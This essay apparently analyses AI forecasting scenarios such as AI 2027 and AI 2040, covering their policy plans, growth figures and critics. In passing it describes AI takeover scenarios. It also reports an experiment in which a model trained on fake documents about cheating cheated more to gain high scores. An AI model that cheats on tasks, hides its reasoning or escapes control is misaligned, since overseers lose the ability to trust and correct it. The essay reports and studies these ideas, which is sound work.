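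The fifth weakness led the team to add a crash programme for verification technology to its draft. Without that technology, each country would expect the other to keep training in secret during the pause, and would have a reason to do the same. The team called the programme "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American effort that hurried Covid vaccines into use.

Dates make this correction more useful. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates the technology would take one to two years to get ready. The deal comes in 2029, so the work has to start in 2027 or 2028, before the president who makes the deal takes office. The team says the discovery changed its policy priorities as well as its plot. An arms control negotiator would probably have raised the problem at once, but people who argue for a pause in general terms can easily put it off.

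The team compares the story to the blueprint a building firm submits when it bids for a contract. A client can reasonably turn away a firm that has no blueprint, but shouldn't hire a firm just because it has one. Likewise, the team doesn't claim that passing the test makes a policy good.

### From 2027 to 2040

*AI 2040* has yearly chapters. The table gives the main events, following Hamamoto.

| Year | What happens |
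|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The US and China agree to declare their chips and pause training, and most of the world joins them |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under shared rules |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50% |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments stop it from going further |
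| 2038 to 2039 | Alignment becomes a science, and people begin to trust AI systems |
| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence |

The default year of 2030 comes from Larsen, who thought at the start of the project that progress had roughly an even chance of being that fast. *AI 2027* had used Kokotajlo's median in the same way. Kokotajlo expects faster progress than the new story shows, and told a Senate subcommittee in September that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. The team is uncertain about the date and wants its scenarios to cover different possibilities. In the announcement, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal, but in the story's racing branch it arrives in early 2031.

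The deal starts with checks that are crude but fairly easy to carry out. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish what they bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. New training stops, but companies can keep running the models they have. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that inspectors could enforce this by limiting the connections between chips. Training needs very fast connections, so a data centre with limited ones would be extremely inefficient for training but could still serve customers.

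In 2030 training restarts under four principles:

- Countries slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident of safety.
- Companies publish nearly all their AI research, though customers' conversations stay private.
- More companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Countries can undo the progress if the deal collapses.

The last principle exists because a delay can make a later race more dangerous. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this problem "dry tinder". The world keeps building chips while the deal holds, so if the deal fails, everyone can race with far more of them. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast.

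According to Hamamoto, companies in the scenario must account for their chips once they hold 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much. Kokotajlo guesses that research could then go about 13 times as fast, so a takeoff that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take four weeks.

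The team's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, each country can destroy or seize the other's new chips without attacking the other's homeland. Both should then have roughly the computing power they had before the deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* also mentions kill switches controlled by the rival, which would serve the same purpose but depend less on where the data centres are.

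More than a dozen supplements explain such details, including how to find hidden chips, how the economy grows and how to align AI. They don't all match the story's premises. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the authors said that the alignment supplement assumes much less time than Plan A allows. The team moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement because, Alexander says, it worried they would put off policymakers in Washington.

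### The five plans and their odds

In the 2028 campaign, the candidates argue about what to do, and in 2029 the unnamed winner carries out one of five plans. The United States makes a deal with China in Plans A and S but not in Plans B, C and D.

Lifland wrote a supplement comparing the plans. The table gives his median estimates, as reported by Hamamoto. The second column shows the time from an automated coder to AI that could take over the world. The last column instead shows the range of odds from five of the six authors.

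| Plan | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and use the time for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company gives up some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
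| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: stop developing more capable AI for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is the most likely. 80,000 Hours reports slightly higher odds for Plan A, 5% to 20%, but that range covers "Plan A (or something like it)", a broader outcome.

Recommending a plan that probably won't happen can still make sense. Lifland estimates a 42% chance of a great future under Plan A and 10% under Plan D, so moving ten percentage points of probability from D to A would raise the overall chance by about three points. He isn't at all confident in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

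His co-authors disagree about how much a slowdown helps. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. For Plan A, the authors' estimates range from 19% to 30%. If Greenblatt based his answers on similar assumptions, he thinks Plan A does little to prevent a takeover and must prefer it for other reasons, such as reducing the risk of war.

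The other plans in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* got much less scrutiny than Plan A. For Plans C and D, *AI 2040* mostly refers readers to the two endings of *AI 2027*. In a forum discussion of it, one author said he had written the alternatives in less detail and left their endings ambiguous. This matters most for Plan S, which the authors think might be better than Plan A.

AI 2040 argues for Plan A over Plan S, a shutdown, because a shutdown would probably collapse within a decade or so. The race would then restart with less progress on safety, because researchers would have had only older AI systems to study. But Plan A also needs a deal that lasts more than a decade, from 2029 to 2040. Countries would plausibly have more reason to stay in a deal that keeps making them richer, but a fair comparison would require writing Plan S year by year too, to see when the shutdown would collapse.

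### What the team recommends and what it predicts

AI 2040 recommends that governments carry out Plan A and predicts what would happen if they did. Alexander explains that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably and try to thwart America when that serves their interests.

China therefore needs reasons to accept the deal. It fears unemployment and unrest, can't rule out losing control of AI, and is behind in the race. *AI 2040* tries to explain this decision the way *AI 2027* explained the theft of Agent-2.

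But American leaders don't face this test. A president could have good reasons to leave the deal or to use it against political enemies, but the story assumes that none does. It can therefore show how the policy might work if the United States adopts it and sticks to it, but not whether the country would do either. Any plan for a government has to assume some cooperation, but this story assumes a lot of it, with several presidents making good decisions over eleven years.

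A commenter on the announcement gave an example of an American incentive missing from the scenario. If voters dislike AI companies and candidates compete to sound bold, the commenter expected one candidate to promise to take the companies over. The commenter also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. AI 2040 includes something similar in Plan B, where the major companies merge into one project under the president. But it doesn't seem to explain why this wouldn't also tempt a president who had chosen Plan A.

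Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, found it hard to tell which events were goals and which the authors included for realism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that many readers had this trouble. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that sorts the two, but some events are hard to place:

- Every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032, while people elsewhere get an average of $1,200. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair, so they have put a forecast inside the policy that they recommend.
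- Nothing important happens in American regulation before the deal with China. Kokotajlo now regrets this and thinks regulation at home should come first.
- Superintelligence follows soon after governments hand some of their powers to AI in 2040. Alexander says this is "just for narrative flow". If trustworthy AI systems said that they needed until 2100, he would wait.

The year in the title is therefore neither a forecast nor quite a recommendation. Ngo suggested removing all the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have rightly complained that the dates were missing. Without dates, the team might also have missed that its pause came before the tools needed to verify it.

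### Testing the 50% growth figure

The most disputed number is growth of about 50% in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Hamamoto, doubted that any realistic scenario could produce it. He pointed out that even 50% over five years, about 8% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country.

The figure is at least consistent with the authors' other numbers. According to a footnote, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which averages 70% a year. (The footnote originally read "200x orders of magnitude", which a reader queried.) 80,000 Hours puts growth at about 85% by 2032 or 2033 and says that countries later limit themselves to one doubling a year. The table also assumes growth of 5% a year in 2030 and 2031, and applies all these rates to the whole world.

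| Period | Growth per year | Size at the end, compared with the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2031 | 5% | 1.1 times |
| 2032 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 2033 | 85% | 3.1 times |
| 2034 to 2039 | 100% | 196 times |

The total is very close to 200 only because the economy doubles every year for six years. A reader who objects to the 50% has even more reason to object to what follows it.

Economists' models give much lower growth rates than the scenario. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a model by Korinek and Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18% a year. If automation takes five years instead, output doubles every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. A model by Epoch AI gave 23% growth in 2027, but in *AI and explosive growth redux* Epoch AI called that result far too aggressive to be plausible. Shenk (2026), in *The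 Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. The scenario's average for the 2030s is more than twice the top of that range.

A much simpler model than the authors' shows what 50% growth would require. Suppose AI and robots can replace workers, so that output grows in proportion to the stock of machines and buildings. The growth rate is then *s*/*k* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that people invest, *k* is the value of the stock in years of output, and *d* is the share of the stock that wears out each year. In a rich country today, *k* is around three or more. With *k* at three and *d* at 5%, the economy would grow by only 28% a year even if people invested all of its output.

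If people invest 40% of output and 10% of the stock wears out each year, growth of 50% needs a *k* of about 0.67, which means machines and buildings must produce output equal to their own value in eight months. Robots that build robot factories might do this, but the need for power stations, mines and planning permission makes it harder. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who works on installing AI in companies, listed less visible obstacles, such as legal liability and unwritten knowledge. The authors say they are uncertain about their economic figures and confident only that AI will transform the economy.

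Mowshowitz considers the growth forecast too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive with much less growth. He is mostly right, because inspectors can count chips in a slow economy too. Slower growth would also remove a problem that worries Alexander. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would become nine times bigger relative to China's in ten years. At 5% and 4%, it would become only about 10% bigger relative to China's. But the payments to citizens, which rise to about $1 million per American adult by 2035, depend entirely on growth close to the story's. If AI took most of the jobs and growth was only 10%, the government would have to pay people far less.

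### Whether the two countries would agree

Many critics reject Plan A because they don't believe superintelligence is coming. Vitalik Buterin, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that he would side with the critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A's authors if he were sure superintelligence was coming by 2030. Since he is sure of neither, he suggested that both sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement, because people had already passed earlier red lines without much thought.

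Some who accept the premise doubt that China would agree to the deal. One critic argued that China might accept equality with America but not a deal that makes American superiority permanent. In the story, America gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and other countries share the rest. Alexander describes the deal as an "enforced tie" that would suit China, but the two countries are tied only in research, which everyone can read. China would still do better than in *AI 2027*, where it has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and it would no longer have to fear America reaching superintelligence first. Whether that is enough for China to agree depends on how far behind its leaders think they are in 2029.

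Another critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres when Canada was chosen because it's an easy target. Mowshowitz thinks the economic benefits could persuade them, and that agreements often look impossible until somebody signs them. During Covid, governments adopted policies that would have sounded absurd a few months earlier, but people could already see the danger by then. The plan in AI 2040 requires voters and leaders to act before AI causes a disaster as large as Covid.

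Ramez Naam objects that the controls on computing and research would be authoritarian, even though the authors mean to prevent authoritarianism. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers that the rules mainly affect specialised AI chips, which are very different from the chips in phones and laptops, and that other industries already live with heavy regulation. His answer is good on chips, but he says less about making companies publish their research, which is a much bigger demand on them.

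### Whether a country could hide a project

Alexander reports that the team estimates investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculated that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. Hamamoto notes that in the scenario itself, each country is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

Kokotajlo's guess about computing power allows a rough check. Suppose China has 20% of the world's chips and hides 1.5% of them, or 0.3% of the world total. A leading company in a race might have 20% of the total, about 67 times as much. The hidden project would then do research at about one-seventh the speed, so a one-year takeoff would take about seven years. The project would also have to build an automated coder first, so more than a decade in total seems reasonable. But the deal runs for eleven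 years, which leaves little margin.

The hidden project would also have the big advantage of being able to read everyone else's research. AI 2040 tries to limit this by getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a country can switch off a data centre but can't take back a leaked algorithm.

In the AI Futures Project forum discussion, one commenter thought this wouldn't be enough, because somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, making it useless to count chips. The commenter wanted governments to restrict research to people with security clearances and punish them for spreading it. One of the authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments had the algorithm, each could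 secretly run it.

A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argued that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare and that researchers have long tried and failed to copy the brain's efficiency. That is some reassurance, but in the story's mid-2030s, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems could look for such a breakthrough, and human researchers' record may be a poor guide to what those systems would find.

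### Changes since July

The authors have kept revising *AI 2040*, with changes recorded as late as 23 September. The payments to citizens, for example, have changed. In July, Alexander wrote that they began at $25,000 in 2033 and reached $1.6 million in 2035, while in October Hamamoto gave $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. Anyone who quotes the figures should say which version they come from.

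The team has changed its policy more than its numbers. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. On 5 August the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can see, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

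Kokotajlo argues for starting with regulation in America because Americans already want it whatever China does, and because China is more likely to join a system that America has shown it will accept. He also says Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so slowing the American companies should slow the Chinese ones too.

In September he told the Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend around half their computing power on AI research and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. By his rule of thumb, this fivefold cut would reduce the pace of research to a little under half. The slowdown would be much smaller than the one in *AI 2040*, but the United States could begin it without waiting for China or for new verification technology.

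## What the authors say the method is for, and the main objections

People write dated narratives for different purposes, and a story can serve one purpose while failing at another. Some writers want to *predict* what will happen. Some want to *illustrate* a possibility, likely or not, by working out what it would look like. Others want to *argue* for a view or a policy by showing that it still makes sense when written out in detail. The table lists the purposes the main projects gave, and its last two columns are an interpretation.

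| Source | Stated purpose | Kind | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2021 | Check that abstract views, especially about extinction or safety, have a plausible concrete version | Argument | Writers change views that they can't turn into a believable story |
| AI Impacts | Develop better intuitions | Illustration | Writers can name something they learned |
| AI Impacts | Notice themes that recur across stories | Illustration | Researchers study a theme because it kept coming up |
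| AI Impacts | Cover more of the plausible futures, to reduce bias | Illustration | The collection includes futures its organisers didn't expect |
| AI Impacts | Keep a collection for others | Illustration | Other people use it |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Learn whether a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed | Illustration | The writer changes an estimate |
| Kokotajlo | Add concrete stories to a mostly abstract debate | Illustration | The debate becomes more specific |
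| Kokotajlo | Write from past to future, without trying to prove a point | Prediction | Events match the story better than they match an equally detailed rival |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | "Predictive accuracy" | Prediction | Events match it better than they match other forecasts |
| *AI 2027* | Notice important questions and start a broad conversation | Illustration | Readers raise questions they had missed |
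| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Recommend a plan | Argument | The plan works even when other actors follow their own interests |

AI Impacts didn't list prediction among its aims. *AI 2027* made it the main goal, although its authors called the task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. They thought it was still worth trying, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. But armed forces probably play such games more to test their plans than to find out what will happen, so the comparison better supports using scenarios to illustrate than to predict.

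A forecast with several purposes is also hard to call a failure, because if events go differently, the author can still say that writing the story was instructive. *AI 2027* named accuracy as its goal, so readers should judge it on accuracy first.

Writers do seem to learn from writing scenarios, though. Kokotajlo told Sun that while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that once one company pulls ahead and begins an intelligence explosion, its rivals have a reason to demand regulation. OpenBrain's rivals do this in the July 2027 section of AI 2027.

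Another idea came from one of the team's games, in which players asked very capable AI to design a lie detector that works on people. Two governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether they planned to break a treaty, which made it easier to agree on one. The president also used the lie detector to test loyalty and found that many people had been faking it, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about this before. Neither idea depends on 2027 being the right year.

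### Multiplying the steps

To get the chance that a whole story comes true, you multiply the chances of its steps, as with the five years of *What 2026 looks like*. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

If 80% is instead each step's chance on its own, 11% is right only if the steps are independent. Suppose they all depend on whether AI progress stays fast, which has a 75% chance. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is about 45%. The figure can also fall below 11% if some steps make others less likely, for example because an early disaster persuades a government to intervene.

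Kokotajlo's method uses the first kind of estimate, so multiplying the estimates is correct. But a low result doesn't make the story useless, because a story that is very likely to go wrong somewhere can still be mostly right. If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance overall, eight of them will happen on average, however they depend on each other.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus made the objection with much lower numbers. He supposed that the story needs eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent, and got about a four in 100 billion chance of all eight. He concluded that he was vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

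Marcus multiplies correctly, but his assumptions are poor. The steps aren't independent, because AI that automates research would make several of the later breakthroughs much more likely. He also says that a missed step would push the timeline back, yet his calculation counts every delay as a complete failure. And his result covers only one ending, in which AI has replaced people with tame, human-like creatures by 2035. AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways, and an estimate of the total danger would have to include them. He gives a good reason to doubt the plot, but not a useful estimate of the danger.

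Kokotajlo accepts the basic point. He told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small".

### Why readers may believe it more

The low probability matters more because people often become less doubtful as details are added, as Tversky and Kahneman found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They started from the *conjunction rule*, a basic law of probability: the probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one.

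In one of their experiments, some forecasters estimated the chance that the United States would break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the forecasters who read about the invasion gave higher estimates on average. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the plainer one as meaning "without an invasion".

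Using separate groups also limits what the experiment shows, because no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. Reading about the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that hadn't occurred to the first. If so, the first group's estimate was probably too low, and the extra detail helped. Similarly, someone who reads about the theft of Agent-2 might reasonably decide that China is more likely to keep up than they had thought. It would be a mistake to raise the estimate for the theft without also raising the estimate for China keeping up by any means.

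Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins has some sympathy for this approach but thinks Gigerenzer goes too far in attacking Kahneman and Tversky's original findings. A scenario writer could easily use frequencies by noting beside a chapter that its events happen in, say, five out of 100 futures that start the same way.

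In a footnote, the AI Futures Project warns about the *simulation heuristic*, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. This can affect writers as well as readers, because someone who has described one future in great detail can imagine it more easily than the futures they haven't written. This is a real danger for a team that spent more than half a year on one story, though the effect can't have been overwhelming, since Kokotajlo moved his median forecast to a later date while they were finishing it.

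His remedy is more stories, so that readers see a tree of possibilities instead of a single path. So far this hasn't worked very well. The team's contest for alternatives drew about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo told Sun that most were of very low quality. In one, life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance.

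### Whether a story avoids scrutiny

A premise is harder to spot and reject in a story than in an argument, because the story presents it as an event that has already happened and then moves on. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* relies on this. He complains, for example, that readers hear about an early version of Agent-3 through a briefing for the President, who agrees that AGI is probably imminent. They learn that politicians are worried about the model but not how it was built.

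He also objects to the account of Agent-2, which improves every day by training on data that other copies produce. Companies can generate mathematics problems and check the answers automatically, but nobody knows how to do this for questions like what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. This is a good objection to predicting an AI that excels at everything. However, OpenBrain mostly needs its models to be good at programming and AI research, where results are easier to check.

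Marcus is less fair when he says the team offers no serious analysis. The scenario's boxes and supplements contain a lot of it, and he calls the timelines supplement thoughtful, although "hidden". He says he read a little of *AI 2027* in draft. A commenter on titotal's critique noted that the team had sent Marcus all of it, including the research. If a prominent critic read only a little of the draft, most ordinary readers probably don't get far into the supplements either.

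For those readers, the research may only make the story look more reliable. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* calls this an "illusion of rigor". The criticism is reasonable, since many people will have trusted the graphs without checking them. But titotal could find errors in the timelines model only because the team had published it. A story with no supplements would have been much harder to check.

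Marcus also made predictions that readers can now check. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025. That looks about right, since the team later concluded it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research that year. But he also expected such agents to remain demos that companies would be debugging "for years", and by the spring of 2026 programmers were using them for real work. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander counts the rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026 among the scenario's successes.

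### The exchange with AI as Normal Technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the method itself. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and make that case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which began as an essay in the same month as *AI 2027*. When Kokotajlo's team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. The team then asked about 2035 and 2045, and saw the pair's lack of concrete scenarios as a weakness.

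They answered that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other side's worldview. They think AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, so laws, habits and institutions have many chances to change the result. They also think these social effects are much harder to predict than the technology, and cite the record of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. So they want governments to become good at coping with surprises instead of preparing for one predicted path.

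Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that institutions still use decades-old statistical methods for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, using an argument rather than a story. The team thinks the most eager users will set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. In any case, the team's scenario needs fast adoption mainly by AI companies, the government and the military.

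The two sides disagree most about whether AI that improves itself could overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. A story can't settle this, because the writer has to assume an answer to decide what happens next.

They made more progress by talking. In July 2025 Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Carlini then drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both teams revised and signed. They agreed that:

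- AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably by the end of 2029.
- AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029.
- If somebody did build and deploy such AI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology.

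The *AI 2027* authors accepted the third point "only barely", and Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts earlier.

This agreement makes the scenario's early chapters a weaker test than they seem, because high benchmark scores can't show which team is right if both teams expected them. Kokotajlo also told Sun, in support of the method, that two people who each write even a one-page scenario can compare them and find the date at which they diverge. The two teams worked out roughly when their expectations diverge even though Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't write a scenario, which qualifies that claim.

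They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and preventing companies from automating their research in secret. A reader can support these policies without believing a particular date.

### Encouraging the race

Marcus supports the aim of slowing AI down but thinks the scenario speeds it up. He argues that companies that want to raise money benefit when outsiders say AGI is close. He adds that a plot about conflict between America and China frightens hawks in both countries, who may then give AI companies more money and power.

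He also says the scenario never considers working with China. That claim is wrong, because China offers a pause in one ending and signs a treaty in the other. But the treaty favours America, so it could still encourage hawks.

Kokotajlo says that the general worry "does keep me up at night a bit". He fears that companies will put *AI 2027* in their presentations to investors, or cite the Chinese rival in its story as a reason to cut corners on safety. He replies that companies would find other excuses for doing what they already want to do, and that the public needs to know about the danger in order to avoid it. He compares silence to refusing to tell passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver will accelerate.

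Both defences assume that the story has little influence on companies but a large effect on everyone else. That is possible, because people at the companies already knew most of its ideas and the public didn't. But everyone else includes officials, some of whom might respond to a story about a race by trying to win it. Kokotajlo gave no example of a company using the scenario this way, so both the fear and the defences are guesses for now.

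The team later recommended a deal with China, which is at least harder to use as an argument for racing. By July 2026, Semafor was also reporting criticism from people who want faster AI progress and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

### Stories as training data

AI models learn from text on the internet, including stories about AI, so some people worry that a story in which AI betrays its makers could teach a future model to do the same. The AI Futures Project responded to this worry in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

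It argues that a model's later training shapes its behaviour much more than the text it is first trained on. In this later stage, companies reward helpful answers and success at difficult tasks, and the team expects this training to matter more and more. Claude, for instance, mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, despite the films about murderous robots in its training data.

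The best evidence for the worry is Hu's 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Hu trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying Claude constantly cheats to get high scores, and another on documents saying it never does. On a task where cheating was tempting, the first version cheated more. Further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the difference, though a slight increase remained in one condition, which Hu's paper doesn't explain. Hu trained the models on a high concentration of these documents, so one story among billions of pages should have far less effect.

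The team also says companies could remove such stories from the training data. In his interview with Sun, Kokotajlo compared an AI that depends on that removal to a rocket with raccoons living in its machinery. He said the crew should remove the raccoons, but also shouldn't fly in that rocket.

These are good replies, with two reservations. *AI 2027* has prompted a lot of commentary, so together they make up more of the text about AI takeovers than a single story normally would. A reader also suggested that a model in a situation unlike its later training might fall back on characters it had read about. The first superintelligence would certainly be in an unfamiliar situation, and experiments on today's models can't rule out that it would fall back on such characters.

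### The costs the authors admit

When the AI Futures Project recommended writing scenarios to test policies, it listed four costs.

| Cost | How it arises | The team's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation on details | Readers can't tell which details the plot depends on, and argue about minor ones | Boxes, footnotes and supplements |
| Length | A scenario takes longer to read than a few principles | A short list of the main ideas for busy policymakers |
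| False confidence | Being specific makes writers surer of themselves, even about parts they skipped over | Outside reviewers |
| Anchoring | People plan for the one future they have read about | Policies that also work in other futures, and more scenarios |

Some of the remedies conflict. Boxes and footnotes show which claims are uncertain, but they make a long text longer. A short list of main ideas avoids the length by leaving out what the boxes and footnotes say about uncertainty.

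The team calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk, because even a writer's best guess may be unlikely. Writing more scenarios is probably the right remedy, but it takes a lot of work, and a new story can balance the old one only once it is about as well known. The team's list of risks also omits the possibility that scenarios encourage a race, although Kokotajlo clearly worries about that.

### What readers did afterwards

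Most of the evidence about influence concerns the size of the audience. Within a few weeks of launching *AI 2027*, team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours says millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Marcus says only that Vance claims to have read it. Neither identifies a decision Vance made because of it.

The scenario got some people to disagree publicly and commit to their own predictions, as the authors had asked, though the results were modest. Alexander had hoped it would be concrete enough for readers to call it totally wrong and write something of their own, and the blogger behind *My AI Predictions for 2027* quoted this hope before doing so. Diego Basch bet the team $100 that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028.

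The *AI 2027* team also hoped to influence particular technical decisions. They would like researchers who are considering letting AI reason in a form that people can't read to remember that this decision doomed humanity in the story. That effect would be valuable, but nobody has documented a case of it.

Funding is a poor measure of *AI 2027*'s influence, because funders were interested in these risks long before it appeared and had already begun spending on them. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises how much attention goes to stopping a future superintelligence. Its evidence includes grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for work on making superhuman AI safe, and $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research.

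The effect on officials is even harder to judge. In a discussion of *AI 2040* linked to the AI Futures Project, one reader said they had always struggled to see who such scenarios were for and doubted that politicians were interested. Vance reportedly read one, which is some evidence against this, though a politician can read a scenario without acting on it.

A fairly simple experiment could at least measure how the story form affects readers' beliefs. Researchers could give half the participants the scenario and the other half a plain list of its main claims and dates, then ask everyone how likely each claim is and how likely all of them are together. If the story's readers gave higher odds to the whole set but not to the separate claims, the storytelling would be making them overconfident. If they also gave higher odds to some of the separate claims, they might have learned about causes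 they wouldn't have thought of from the list.
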